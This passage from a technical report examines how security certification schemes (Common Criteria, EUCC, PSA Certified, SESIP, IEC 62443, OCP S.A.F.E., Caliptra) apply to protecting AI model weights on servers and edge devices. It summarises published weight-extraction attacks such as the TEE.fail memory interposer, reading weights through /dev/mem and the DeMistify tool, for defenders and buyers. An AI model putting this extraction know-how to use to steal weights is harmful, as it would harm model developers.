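- The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs with the device and whether anyone might notice. If the secret expires before the attack can finish, the attack doesn't count as exploitable.

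Evaluators must score the whole attack path, from preparation until the attacker reaches something the product protects. They must not score each step separately and add up the results, because that would count the same tools and skills several times. The vendor can challenge the score before certification. If the vendor and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides.

A product's resistance depends on the lowest-scoring attack that succeeds against it. The next table combines ENISA's thresholds with the AVA_VAN grades that require them.

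| Lowest-scoring successful attack | The product resists attackers up to | Enough for | EAL that includes this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | No rating | None | None |
| 14 to 15.5 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 16 to 24.5 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 |
| 25 to 34.5 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 |
| 35 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6 and EAL7 |

A product can therefore pass even if evaluators know a working attack on it. At AVA_VAN.3, it can pass as long as the attack scores at least 16.

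### A trial score for the DDR5 interposer attack

TEE.fail, which steals an Intel server's attestation key by recording traffic to its DDR5 memory, is a useful test of the scale. The score below is illustrative, not a laboratory's finding. It treats the whole server in the running example as the target of evaluation, includes physical attacks, and counts the attack as complete when the key broker releases the model key to the customer.

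| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than a month | 5 | Up to a day | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Proficient | 1 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access to samples | One fully operational server | 4 | One fully operational server | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
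| Total | | 14 | | 11 |

The sum is 25, exactly the threshold for resisting attackers with Moderate potential.

Elapsed time is the least certain rating. Chuang and colleagues had to build the interposer and then get the right data to pass through it. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, to activate TDX or SGX, and the researchers could watch only one channel. They therefore worked out which addresses belong to which module and changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. More than 180 hours of labour seems a safe guess for this work. A day is a cautious estimate for repeating the attack. Schneier calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", but that can hardly include assembling the equipment and preparing the software.

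Expertise drops from expert to proficient because the second attacker has instructions. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could carry out the attack with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers. ENISA counts a soldering iron as standard equipment, but its closest entry to a logic analyser is signal analysers, which it lists as specialised. The window of opportunity adds no points because the customer owns the machine and guards the room.

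Other reasonable choices move the total a long way.

| Change to the assumptions | Score | The server resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 | Moderate |
| Repeating the attack takes under an hour | 23 | Enhanced-Basic |
| With published instructions, a proficient person can adapt the attack in a week | 21 | Enhanced-Basic |
| The thief is a technician who needs several hours in a guarded room | 28 | Moderate |
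| The evaluator counts the home-made interposer as bespoke | 29 | Moderate |
| As in the 23- and 21-point cases, and a test server and standard equipment are enough | 13 | No rating |
| Finding the attack also takes experts in several fields and sensitive design knowledge, and the equipment is bespoke | 35 | High |

A score in the twenties is more plausible than either extreme, which would require every doubtful choice to go the same way. The lowest score would require evaluators to rate the equipment as standard. That is hard to justify for TEE.fail but easier for DDRop, which uses a cheap board with a published design. The highest score would require them to count the researchers' reverse engineering as sensitive knowledge, which would partly count it twice because it already raises the score for time.

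Any score in the twenties would be enough for AVA_VAN.3, and a score of 25 or more would be enough for AVA_VAN.4. A server could therefore qualify for its certificate even if a physical attack that is in scope succeeds with $1,000 worth of second-hand equipment. Developers who want a certificate that rules out this attack should ask for AVA_VAN.5 and include theft by the machine's own operator among the threats in the security target.

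The total reaches 25 partly because ENISA designed the method for products whose working units are hard to obtain. Eight of the points come from access to fully operational servers. Awarding points for access makes sense for a payment terminal loaded with real bank keys, but anyone with enough money can buy a Xeon server, and the customer in the running example already has one. Without those eight points, the total would be 17.

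The scale is also rather insensitive to price. The fall from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000 might not change the score at all, since ENISA lists signal analysers as specialised regardless of price, though an evaluator could still move a very expensive instrument up to bespoke. No factor reflects what the thief stands to gain. A month of expert work may deter someone who wants to copy a bus pass, but it is little effort relative to the value of a frontier model.

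Scores also fall as attacks become familiar. When researchers invent a new type of attack, the certification body decides how long their development work counts toward the score. After that, evaluators may no longer award points for the time and expertise spent developing it, although they can still award some for adapting the attack to a different product. A score from 2025 would therefore be a poor guide to the security of a server that has to protect a model until 2030.

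### Two levels in the European scheme

The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, is based on Common Criteria and has two levels, "substantial" for products evaluated at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" for those evaluated at AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. A "high" certificate does not necessarily mean that a product resists attackers with High attack potential, because AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance only to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential.

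NVIDIA obtained its DRIVE OS certificate from the Dutch national scheme rather than EUCC. The AVA_VAN.3 evaluation would match EUCC's "high" level even though it excluded every physical attack. A contract that demands only "EUCC high" would therefore give the developer in the running example little protection. The contract should also name the AVA_VAN grade, the parts of the server inside the target of evaluation, and the physical attacks that the security target has to cover.

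EUCC generally reserves AVA_VAN.4 and 5 for smartcards and similar devices, for hardware with security boxes, and for product types with a suitable protection profile on an official list. To get an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of an ordinary GPU server, its maker would have to add a physical envelope, get a new profile onto the list or argue for an exception.

### Profiles for server processors and GPUs

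The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) contains the current lists and makes ENISA's present scoring method binding. The recommended profiles cover passports, signature devices, SIM cards, payment terminals, HSMs and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. None covers a server CPU, GPU or AI accelerator.

Some of the profiles cover parts that a GPU server may contain or depend on:

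- One profile covers Trusted Platform Modules. A certified module helps protect the record of how a server started, but it does not encrypt the server's main memory.
- A profile for a "secure sub-system" covers a protected block inside a larger chip. A processor maker could use it for the block that holds its signing keys, which would still leave open what happens to a key that passes through main memory.
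- The list has a general profile for trusted execution environments, dating from the previous decade. The term covers products very different from TDX and SEV-SNP, so a certificate that refers to this profile needs the same careful reading as any other.
- Several profiles cover HSMs, and the regulation lists one for trust services, such as electronic signatures, among those certified at AVA_VAN.4 or 5. The developer could use an HSM certified against it at the key broker, after checking whether its security target assumes a guarded room.

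A server processor or GPU may have a certificate even though no protection profile exists for it, because a vendor can write a security target without a profile, as NVIDIA did for DRIVE OS. A developer should therefore look up the exact model in the Common Criteria portal and check whether the certificate covers the chip, some block within it or only its software.

CPU makers' exclusions limit what such a certificate could offer. AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model, and Intel excludes interposers. If either company carried its exclusion into a security target, TEE.fail would be out of scope and evaluators would not score it. The trial score of 25 is possible only if a vendor promises that its product will resist attacks by the operator.

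### Patches and new attacks

An EUCC certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so the scheme needs rules for updates. The European Commission classifies a change as minor if it does not weaken the assurance behind the certificate, and as major if it might. A vendor can handle minor changes through a maintenance procedure, without a new evaluation of the product's security functions. Major changes require re-evaluation, and many small changes can together amount to a major one.

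A fix for an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change because even a narrow repair can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. The most urgent updates therefore go through the slowest certification process, and if a key broker requires the latest firmware, the certificate may again be for an older version. To reduce this problem, EUCC lets a vendor have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, so that the vendor can release an urgent fix before the certificate is updated.

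No patch can repair the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, and Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic in 2026. For such cases the scheme provides a reassessment, in which evaluators consider how the threats to an unchanged product have changed. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

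Under a different scope, the vendor might now assume that the hardware is in a guarded building. The hardware would then have a valid certificate again, under the same product name, but no protection against the attack that caused the failure. The developer can detect this by comparing the old and new security targets. Since the 2025 amendment, ENISA has had to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate on its website, in English as well as in the original language.

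## Certification of phones, vehicles and other edge devices

Suppose the developer in the running example also sells the customer a smaller model that spots faulty parts, built into an assembly-line camera. The camera costs much less than a GPU server, fits in a rucksack and may run for years without an internet connection. A full Common Criteria evaluation of every such product would be slow and expensive, so device makers mostly use lighter schemes that examine one chip or part of a chip.

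### How a small device stores and runs a model

A device normally keeps its model as a file in flash memory, which retains data without power. Anyone who removes the flash chip can read the file, so a careful developer encrypts the weights and protects the key separately. Device makers have four main tools for this:

- Fuses inside the main chip can hold a secret key. The maker sets them once, before delivery, and nobody can change them back.
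- Secure boot works much as it does on the server, but it starts from code in the chip's read-only memory, and the fuses fix which signatures the chip accepts.
- Arm TrustZone divides the processor into a "normal world", which runs Linux or Android, and a "secure world", which runs a small operating system of its own. The hardware stops normal-world programs from reading secure-world memory, so TrustZone is the usual TEE on small devices.
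- A secure element is a separate or built-in chip component that resists physical attack, like the chip in a bank card. It can keep a key but has far too little memory for most models.

Secure boot therefore protects a model better here than on the GPU server, because the camera's owner cannot rewrite the fuses.

When the camera starts, a program in the secure world uses the fused key to decrypt the weights. If the model runs on the main processor inside the secure world, the weights can stay there. But many models run on an accelerator, such as a GPU or a neural processing unit (NPU), which on a small device usually shares the main memory with the processor. Unless the maker has also used TrustZone to protect the accelerator's part of that memory, the ordinary operating system can read the decrypted weights.

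TrustZone controls access to memory but doesn't normally encrypt it, so an attacker who opens the case can chill the memory chips and read the secure world's data from them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardiaNN, a research design that adds encryption to address this.

### Reading weights from shared memory

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) demonstrated the problem on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other machines. The attacking program used a standard NVIDIA driver interface to find where the weights were in physical memory, then read them through `/dev/mem`, a Linux file that gives access to that memory. It recovered every byte of the weights of all three models tested: two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and a small language model, DistilBERT-Tiny.

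The attack required root privileges (full administrative control of the operating system), but no software flaw or physical access to the hardware. Naskar had loaded the models unencrypted, so someone with root could probably have just copied the original files. The result matters more for devices that store their weights encrypted and decrypt them into shared memory, where the same method should work.

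How easily an owner can get root varies widely by device. On a locked phone, the owner would first have to find a flaw in the operating system. On a camera that runs Linux, the customer's technicians may administer the system and have root from the first day. A maker can restrict `/dev/mem`, but that helps only if secure boot also stops the customer from installing a kernel without the restriction.

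### How thieves take models from apps

Thieves can often steal a model by copying it from an app's package, without reading the device's memory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences from 2019 to 2025. In one of the studies they describe, researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Copying the models from the app packages worked for 48.81% of them. The same researchers found that attacks through memory or side channels, which succeed in the laboratory, often fail on real apps.

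A tool called DeMistify gives a thief a working copy of an app's model without defeating the app's encryption. It finds and runs the code that loads and calls the model, and an app that decrypts its weights for a legitimate user will also decrypt them for DeMistify. The tool reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

Research on defences has concentrated on software attacks. Of the 44 defence papers, 27 protect intellectual property such as weights, and only three deal with physical attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call for standards to evaluate the security of on-device AI, which would help buyers compare designs.

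### What protection costs on small devices

*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) runs MobileNetV2 inside TrustZone on a Jetson AGX Orin, the Xavier's successor. It compiles the model to WebAssembly, a portable program format, so that developers do not have to rewrite it for the secure world. The developer burns a key into the device's fuses before delivery, and the secure world derives the model's decryption key from it. The device therefore needs no key broker and can start offline, but the developer cannot refuse a key to a device it no longer trusts.

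Inference with the same WebAssembly program took 5.61% longer in the secure world than under Linux. WebAssembly itself adds further overhead, so the protected model took about twice as long as an ordinary Linux program. A version without WebAssembly was 14.9 MiB, which was too large to load in the secure world.

All of these tests used the main processor. Programs in this secure world cannot run several threads at once or use the GPU, so a model that normally runs on a GPU would probably slow down far more than these tests measured. The delay may be acceptable for a camera that checks one part a second, but not for a car that must react to a pedestrian.

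*VECODI*, a design for much smaller devices, uses a variant of TrustZone for microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors and appliances. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) tested it on a board whose 64 KB of secure memory could not hold their 76 KB image classifier, so they ran the model in ordinary memory. While the model is idle, the secure world blocks other software from that memory. To run the model, it reopens the memory but turns off interrupts, so no other program on the single-core chip can run until the model has finished.

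This protection added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to an inference of about 1.16 seconds. During setup, authorising a user takes 457 milliseconds, and checking the program and decrypting the protected weights takes 77. A device would not normally repeat these steps for each inference. An optional signed proof of the result adds another 230 milliseconds each time.

In the test, Kiri and colleagues also encrypted only the model's last three layers, about half of the weights by size, and left the rest readable in flash. A developer could encrypt the whole model, but this would use more memory and lengthen the setup.

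*VECODI* also addresses attacks that copy a model by collecting its answers. The developer signs a limit on the number of inferences, and the secure world refuses any request beyond it. In the paper's own tests, the system rejected requests over the limit and old requests that an attacker resent. The developer still has to find a limit that allows normal use but leaves a thief with too few answers to train an imitation.

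### Decrypting weights inside the accelerator

Naskar proposes to keep the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypt them on their way into the accelerator's own small memory. A circuit between the two would compute a mask from the model's key and the address of each 64-byte block:

*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*(*P*)

Here *M* is a block of weights, *P* its address, *K*(*P*) the mask and *C* the encrypted block. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two strings of bits so that applying the same mask again restores the original. If every address had the same mask, anyone could combine two encrypted blocks to cancel it:

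*C*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *C*<sub>2</sub> = *M*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *M*<sub>2</sub>

Models often contain long runs of zeros. If *M*<sub>2</sub> is all zeros, the result is *M*<sub>1</sub>, so a thief could read weights without the key. Making the mask depend on the address prevents this.

The circuit can compute the mask while it waits for the data, which should hide most of the delay. On the Xavier, Naskar measured 16.8 nanoseconds for a software version of the encryption step and 43.2 nanoseconds for a memory access. The design should therefore retain about 98% of normal memory speed, but this is a projection because nobody has built the chip.

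Naskar also says that encryption which works on whole 4 KB memory pages would fetch up to 32 times as much data, and cites Intel's and AMD's memory encryption as examples. Those processors encrypt much smaller blocks, so the design's advantage over them is probably far smaller. A practical difficulty is that the developer would have to know where in memory the weights will sit before encrypting them, or the device would have to re-encrypt them when it loads the model. The design also lacks a check for altered data, which Naskar considers the most urgent gap.

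None of these projects demonstrates protection against someone who opens the case and attacks the working chips. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude invasive physical attacks, giving TEE.fail as an example. Kiri and colleagues consider an attacker who reads out the flash memory, but not side channels, deliberately induced faults or invasive changes to the hardware. Naskar's design covers a memory interposer, but this protection has not been demonstrated.

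### The device schemes compared

| Scheme | Who runs it | Who tests | Length of evaluation | Physical attack | Accelerator and stored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA Certified | GlobalPlatform | Licensed laboratories | 25 days of work at Level 2, 35 at Level 3 | Levels 3 and 4; for keys only at "Level 2 + Secure Element" | Normally outside |
| SESIP (EN 17927) | GlobalPlatform | Licensed laboratories | Varies with product and level | When the vendor claims resistance to a physical attacker | Inside only if the vendor includes them |
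| GlobalPlatform TEE certification | GlobalPlatform | Accredited laboratories | Varies with product | Some attacks, such as reading out the flash | A model that the TEE stores may be inside; the accelerator is normally outside |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | The IEC publishes the standard; separate programmes certify products | Certification bodies and their laboratories | Varies with product and level | Tamper protection from IEC level 2, without an attack score | Inside as parts of the device, but without specific requirements |

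GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, now runs three of the four schemes. Its schemes use much of the same method, so several GlobalPlatform certificates on one device are less independent than they may look.

### PSA Certified

Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, launched PSA Certified with several partners in 2019. GlobalPlatform (2025) announced in September 2025 that it was taking over the scheme. GlobalPlatform (2026) also took on the related programming interfaces in June 2026 and said that Arm would chair the working group.

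GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Governance* (2025) sets out who may test and certify. At Level 1, the applicant answers a questionnaire about the chip, system software or device. A laboratory assesses the answers, and a certification body reviews the assessment. The certificate can cover a device built on an uncertified chip, so a "PSA Certified" label on a camera may mean only that its maker gave satisfactory answers.

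From Level 2 upwards, a laboratory tests the chip's root of trust, the small set of security functions on which the other software depends. PSA Certified sets 25 days for Level 2 testing, which covers software attacks that a thief could repeat on many devices. It sets 35 days for Level 3, which adds physical attacks and more sophisticated side-channel and fault attacks.

Those 35 days include studying the documents, planning the tests and writing the report. According to PSA Certified, evaluators search the research literature for known attacks and have access to the source code. Level 3 is therefore a useful check against published attacks, but evaluators have limited time to invent one as elaborate as TEE.fail.

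Two PSA Certified categories emphasize the protection of cryptographic keys. Applus+ Laboratories' *PSA Certified Security Evaluations* describes "Level 2 + Secure Element" as Level 2 with substantial physical protection for cryptographic keys and operations. The other category, Level 4, requires AVA_VAN.4, the Common Criteria grade for resisting attackers with Moderate attack potential. However, GlobalPlatform's certificate template offers Level 4 only for secure elements and root-of-trust components, not for a whole chip.

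A Level 3 certificate for the camera's chip would be good evidence that the customer cannot easily extract the key that protects the model, but it would not show whether the accelerator leaves decrypted weights in shared memory. The model file and the accelerator are normally outside the root of trust, so evaluators have no reason to try Naskar's attack.

### SESIP

SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, adapts Common Criteria to connected devices. European standards bodies adopted it as EN 17927, and GlobalPlatform maintains the method and licenses the certification bodies. SESIP has five levels, and Arm says it is the basis for PSA Certified's Levels 2 and 3.

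A buyer can't tell from a SESIP level alone whether evaluators tried physical attacks, because the vendor chooses security functions from a catalogue and resistance to a physical attacker is a separate claim. GlobalPlatform's rules for PSA certification bodies, for example, require experience at "SESIP level 4 with physical attacker", which states the claim in addition to the level. The buyer should therefore check the device's security target for that claim as well as checking the level.

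SESIP also lets a device maker reuse certificates for the parts it buys, which avoids testing the same chip again for every product. Security Buyer's *GlobalPlatform to support SESIP IoT evaluation standard* describes this as a quicker and easier way to show compliance. However, certificates for a processor and a secure element may not cover the wires and memory between them. If the weights cross those wires unencrypted, the developer needs an evaluation of the assembled device.

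SESIP could help because it lets a vendor define a larger platform that includes the accelerator, its driver and the model store, and claim that this platform keeps the model weights confidential. The laboratory would then have to test that claim. Vendors probably wouldn't widen the scope unless a buyer asked, because a wider scope costs more and gives evaluators more places to find a flaw.

### GlobalPlatform's certification of TEEs and secure elements

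GlobalPlatform also certifies TEEs against its own protection profile. The profile fits the running example unusually well in one respect, because it treats the device's user as a possible attacker when the TEE holds someone else's assets. Film studios have long faced this problem, since viewers own the phones and televisions that decrypt the films.

The profile protects the data and keys of programs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so it can cover model weights that such a program stores. It requires resistance to attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential, which is a modest requirement for a valuable model. It covers attempts to read secrets from flash but offers little assurance against a determined owner with an interposer. The certificate does not cover the confidentiality of weights once a program sends them to an accelerator outside the TEE.

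Buyers also need to distinguish this security certificate from support for GlobalPlatform's programming interface. Vandenberghe and colleagues used OP-TEE, an open-source secure-world operating system that implements the interface. A system that does so can run programs written for the interface, but a laboratory may not have tested its resistance to attack.

GlobalPlatform's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 13 billion active bank cards, 9 billion SIMs and 400 million secure components in vehicles. It also says that TEEs following GlobalPlatform standards handled more than $1.6 trillion of contactless phone payments in 2024. These systems mostly protect keys, identities and transactions, which need very little memory compared with a language model.

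Secure elements have their own profile. The *Certification Report* (2026) from CCN, the Spanish certification body, covers version 2.0. The certificate applies to the profile itself, which is a set of requirements, so a chip maker that follows it still needs an evaluation of its own chip.

### IEC 62443-4-2

IEC 62443-4-2 sets security requirements for components of industrial control systems, such as controllers, network equipment and factory cameras. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standard but leaves testing to others. Programmes such as ISASecure issue certificates through accredited certification bodies.

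The IEC standard has four levels, which are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5. Level 1 is for accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 is for skilled attackers with extensive resources. From level 2, an embedded device must resist and detect physical tampering, check that its startup software is authentic and protect its diagnostic ports. At level 3, it must also notify someone of a tampering attempt.

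These requirements apply to the whole device, so the standard covers more of the camera than a root-of-trust certificate does. But the standard has no equivalent of the attack-potential score. A laboratory can confirm that a tamper switch works without estimating how long a thief would need to bypass it.

IEC 62443 also assumes that the plant's operator can be trusted. Its requirements help the "asset owner", the company responsible for the control system, keep intruders out. In the running example, that company is the customer suspected of theft, so a tamper alarm that alerts its own control room does not help the developer.

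### Whether the schemes protect model weights

None of the four schemes appears to name model weights as an asset to protect. They use broader categories that may include weights: data belonging to a trusted program, data in secure storage, or information that only authorised users may read. A developer could classify model weights under any of these, but cannot assume that the laboratory did.

The categories also suit stored weights better than weights in use. A laboratory could confirm that the camera encrypts its model file without ever examining the accelerator's memory. The developer should ask the camera's maker to list the decrypted weights in the security target, include the accelerator and shared memory in the scope, and name the camera's owner as an attacker. PSA Certified Level 3 for the chip would then support the claim about the key, while a wider SESIP evaluation could cover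 the weights.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, and sorts these products into classes by their main function. GlobalPlatform's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) says the organisation is aligning SESIP and PSA Certified to help manufacturers comply with the Act.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
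|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products, probably including phones and the factory camera | The manufacturer |
| Important, Class I | Operating systems, routers, home security cameras, processors with security functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised EU standards or certification; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, Class II | Hypervisors, firewalls, tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
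| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements, smart meter gateways, hardware with security boxes | An outside body; the European Commission may make an EU certificate compulsory |

A product does not move into a higher class just because it contains a component from that class. A camera maker could therefore buy a tamper-resistant processor that an outside body has assessed, connect it to unprotected memory and do its own assessment of the finished camera. The value of the AI model on the camera does not affect the camera's class either.

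A PSA Certified or SESIP certificate can support the maker's case but does not replace any outside assessment the Act requires. GlobalPlatform's certificate template has an optional field for whether the product passed a section on the Act. The European scheme EUCC is legally stronger because the Act accepts certificates from EU schemes at the "substantial" level or higher where the Commission has specified them.

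The Act exempts cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-safety approval rules, as well as medical devices and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. A developer that puts a model in a car therefore cannot rely on the Act's classes to require an outside assessment.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Rules for the bodies that will assess products have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The product requirements and assessments apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, but the reporting duty covers them too.

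One requirement is to protect the confidentiality of stored and processed data, "personal or other", which is broad enough to include model weights. But the maker decides which protections are appropriate through its own risk assessment, and it may consider only the risks to the camera's users, not the risk that a user copies the model.

The reporting duty has a similar gap. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The customer owns the camera, so a flaw that the customer uses to extract its weights apparently does not meet that definition, and the maker may have no duty to report it.

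## Hardware and firmware reviews run by industry nonprofits

The Cyber Resilience Act lets many manufacturers assess their own products. Companies that run large data centres have long wanted more than manufacturers' own assurances, so many hired outside experts to audit the firmware in the devices they bought. The results usually stayed with the company that had requested the audit, as Bryankel explained in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (2023), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog.

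In 2023, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project (OCP) to set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), a single review that every customer can use. OCP is a nonprofit through which data-centre operators and hardware companies share designs. S.A.F.E. produces a signed list of the reviewer's findings, whereas GlobalPlatform's schemes produce a certificate.

### From source code to a signed report

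Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a hardware maker, such as a GPU vendor, picks a reviewer from the project's approved list, and the two agree on what the review will cover. They start from a threat model, which lists the device's secrets, its likely attackers and where they could attack. If the maker has no threat model, the reviewer writes one.

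The reviewer then reads the firmware's source code, including the ROM, the permanent code that runs first. The maker also supplies circuit diagrams, internal design documents and access to its engineers, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* by Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), who work for the approved reviewer NCC Group. This gives the reviewer a big advantage over the academic researchers who had to piece together NVIDIA's confidential-computing design from scattered sources.

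The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes and writes two reports. The detailed report goes to the maker, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. The short report is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the vendor, the device and the exact firmware (by its hash), summarises the scope of the review, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score. The maker can claim OCP's endorsement only if the short report appears in OCP's public repository.

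A S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a sales page from one of the three founding reviewers, vendors may call a product "OCP S.A.F.E. Approved" if its review has been published. An approved product can therefore have unfixed vulnerabilities, so buyers have to check the list of vulnerabilities in its review.

### Three scopes

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | What it could reveal in the running example |
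|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code and architecture: startup checks, passwords left in the code, debugging access, use of cryptography | A bug that lets the customer load altered firmware |
| 2 | The boundaries between components, including TEEs, attestation and encrypted links | A way for the host to reach data inside the TEE |
| 3 | Resistance to glitches (brief electrical or other disturbances that make a chip misbehave) and to side channels | A way to extract a signing key from the chip |

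Each scope builds on the one before. At Scopes 2 and 3, reviewers also read the code that describes the chip's circuits. In one Scope 2 review, Kondziela and colleagues' company found unclear boundaries between a device's main system and its new TEE, which could have let one exploit the other. In Scope 3 work on another device, reviewers tried to glitch the main chip into skipping its firmware checks and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

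A maker can have different parts of one chip reviewed at different scopes. The Open Compute Project (OCP) gives the example of a CPU with Scope 3 for its root of trust and Scope 2 for the cores that run applications. OCP's description of Scope 3 mentions only glitches and side channels, so a buyer who sees "Scope 3" on that CPU's report can't assume that anyone attacked its memory connection with an interposer. A reviewer could include that attack, because the threat model should list connections between chips that carry sensitive data. But the maker helps to set the scope, and Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their own threat models, so the buyer should check whether the report names the attack.

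### Published reviews

The early reports cover different kinds of parts, and none of the reports described below would be enough to determine whether the server in the running example protects the weights.

- AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a public short report, for its MI300X GPUs, according to Bryankel. Its firmware hash would be no use for checking an NVIDIA GPU.
- SK hynix published a short report on its PE9010 solid-state drive. IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E* (2026) describes the public report on this product line as threat modelling, which identifies possible attacks but does not test them. The drive in the running example holds only encrypted weights anyway.
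- AMI, which writes server firmware, published reports on its Aptio startup firmware for AMD's "Genoa" servers and its MegaRAC software for baseboard management controllers. These reviews concern firmware, so they cannot show whether the processor's memory encryption withstands a physical attack.

AMI's reports are useful against a different threat from the one in Fabricked, which used malicious motherboard firmware. The customer can replace the motherboard firmware on its own server, so a review of the genuine version helps the developer only if the server's signed evidence shows which version is running.

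### From a reviewed hash to a reference value

Suppose a short report gives 9B41 as the hash of version 4.2 of a management controller's firmware. The developer checks the reviewer's signature, confirms that OCP still approves the reviewer, and decides whether the vulnerabilities listed in the report are acceptable. If they are, the developer adds 9B41 to the reference values that its verifier accepts. When the server next requests the model key, its root of trust reports the hash of the firmware it measured, and the verifier checks that hash against the reference values.

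The hashes match only if the reviewer and the chip hashed the same bytes. A reviewer might hash the whole update file while the chip measures only the part it loads, so the maker has to state what each hash covers. IOActive says short reports now use CoRIM, a standard format for supplying reference values to verifiers, so the developer doesn't have to copy hashes by hand. Intel planned a live demonstration of attestation backed by short reports as early as October 2023.

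Bryankel argues that this combination removes the need to trust any single entity, because the reviewer is independent of both the device maker and the cloud operator. This holds for the firmware's quality, but the developer still relies on the chip maker's signing keys, so a customer with a stolen key could report 9B41 from a machine running anything.

A new firmware version has a new hash even if the maker changes only one line. OCP's framework requires a review of every production version, but a follow-up review concentrates on the changes and their side effects. IOActive, which sells both kinds of review, forecasts that a follow-up will take 75–90% less code-review effort than the first assessment. From 1 January 2027, OCP will also require reviewers to supplement their own work with AI-assisted review.

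If a known flaw in reviewed firmware affects the weights and the maker has signed a fix, installing the fix will usually be safer than waiting for the new report. A short follow-up review should at least be faster than the re-evaluation that EUCC requires for a security fix.

Since 20 October 2025, Microsoft has required most outside companies that want it to sign their startup firmware to get a S.A.F.E. audit, at Scope 1 or higher, at least every 12 months. A vulnerability or major code change brings the next audit forward. Smaller updates can still go unreviewed for most of a year, and Scope 1 does not cover physical attacks.

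### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, publishes its firmware and circuit logic. Outsiders can therefore read the code themselves instead of relying on a short report by a reviewer who has seen secret code. The four companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation on the project.

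When a chip starts, it passes its code and settings to Caliptra, which records their hashes and signs a report on them. It derives its signing keys by a method called DICE, which in simplified form works like this:

*K* = *F*(*S*, *H*)

Here *S* is a secret unique to the chip, *H* is the hash of the next piece of firmware, *F* is a function that is impractical to reverse, and *K* is the secret from which that firmware's keys are derived. Altered firmware has a different *H* and gets different keys, so it cannot sign as the approved version.

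Caliptra keeps its most important secrets in a vault that software cannot read. TEE.fail recorded the main memory traffic of Intel's signing software to steal its key, so a processor that signed its TEE reports inside such a vault would probably have resisted that attack. But Caliptra does not encrypt the server's main memory, and a customer could still try to take over the virtual machine with DDRop and read the model key there.

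CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification assumes an attacker who can probe the chip's pins, disturb its voltage and measure its emissions, but not one who opens the chip package. It strongly recommends countermeasures against glitches and power analysis but does not require them. The project leaves physical design, manufacturing and certification to each chip maker, so two chips with the same Caliptra code may differ greatly in how well they resist a thief.

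### What outsiders could learn from the Caliptra review

Microsoft commissioned a S.A.F.E. review of Caliptra in 2023, and NCC Group published the full report. Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing the ROM and firmware (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023, *Caliptra Security Assessment*). The most serious ROM flaw would have let a malicious chip interfere with the hashing circuit, so that Caliptra checked a clean firmware image and then loaded a malicious one. According to NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment*, the consultants found 26 vulnerabilities in all, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication.

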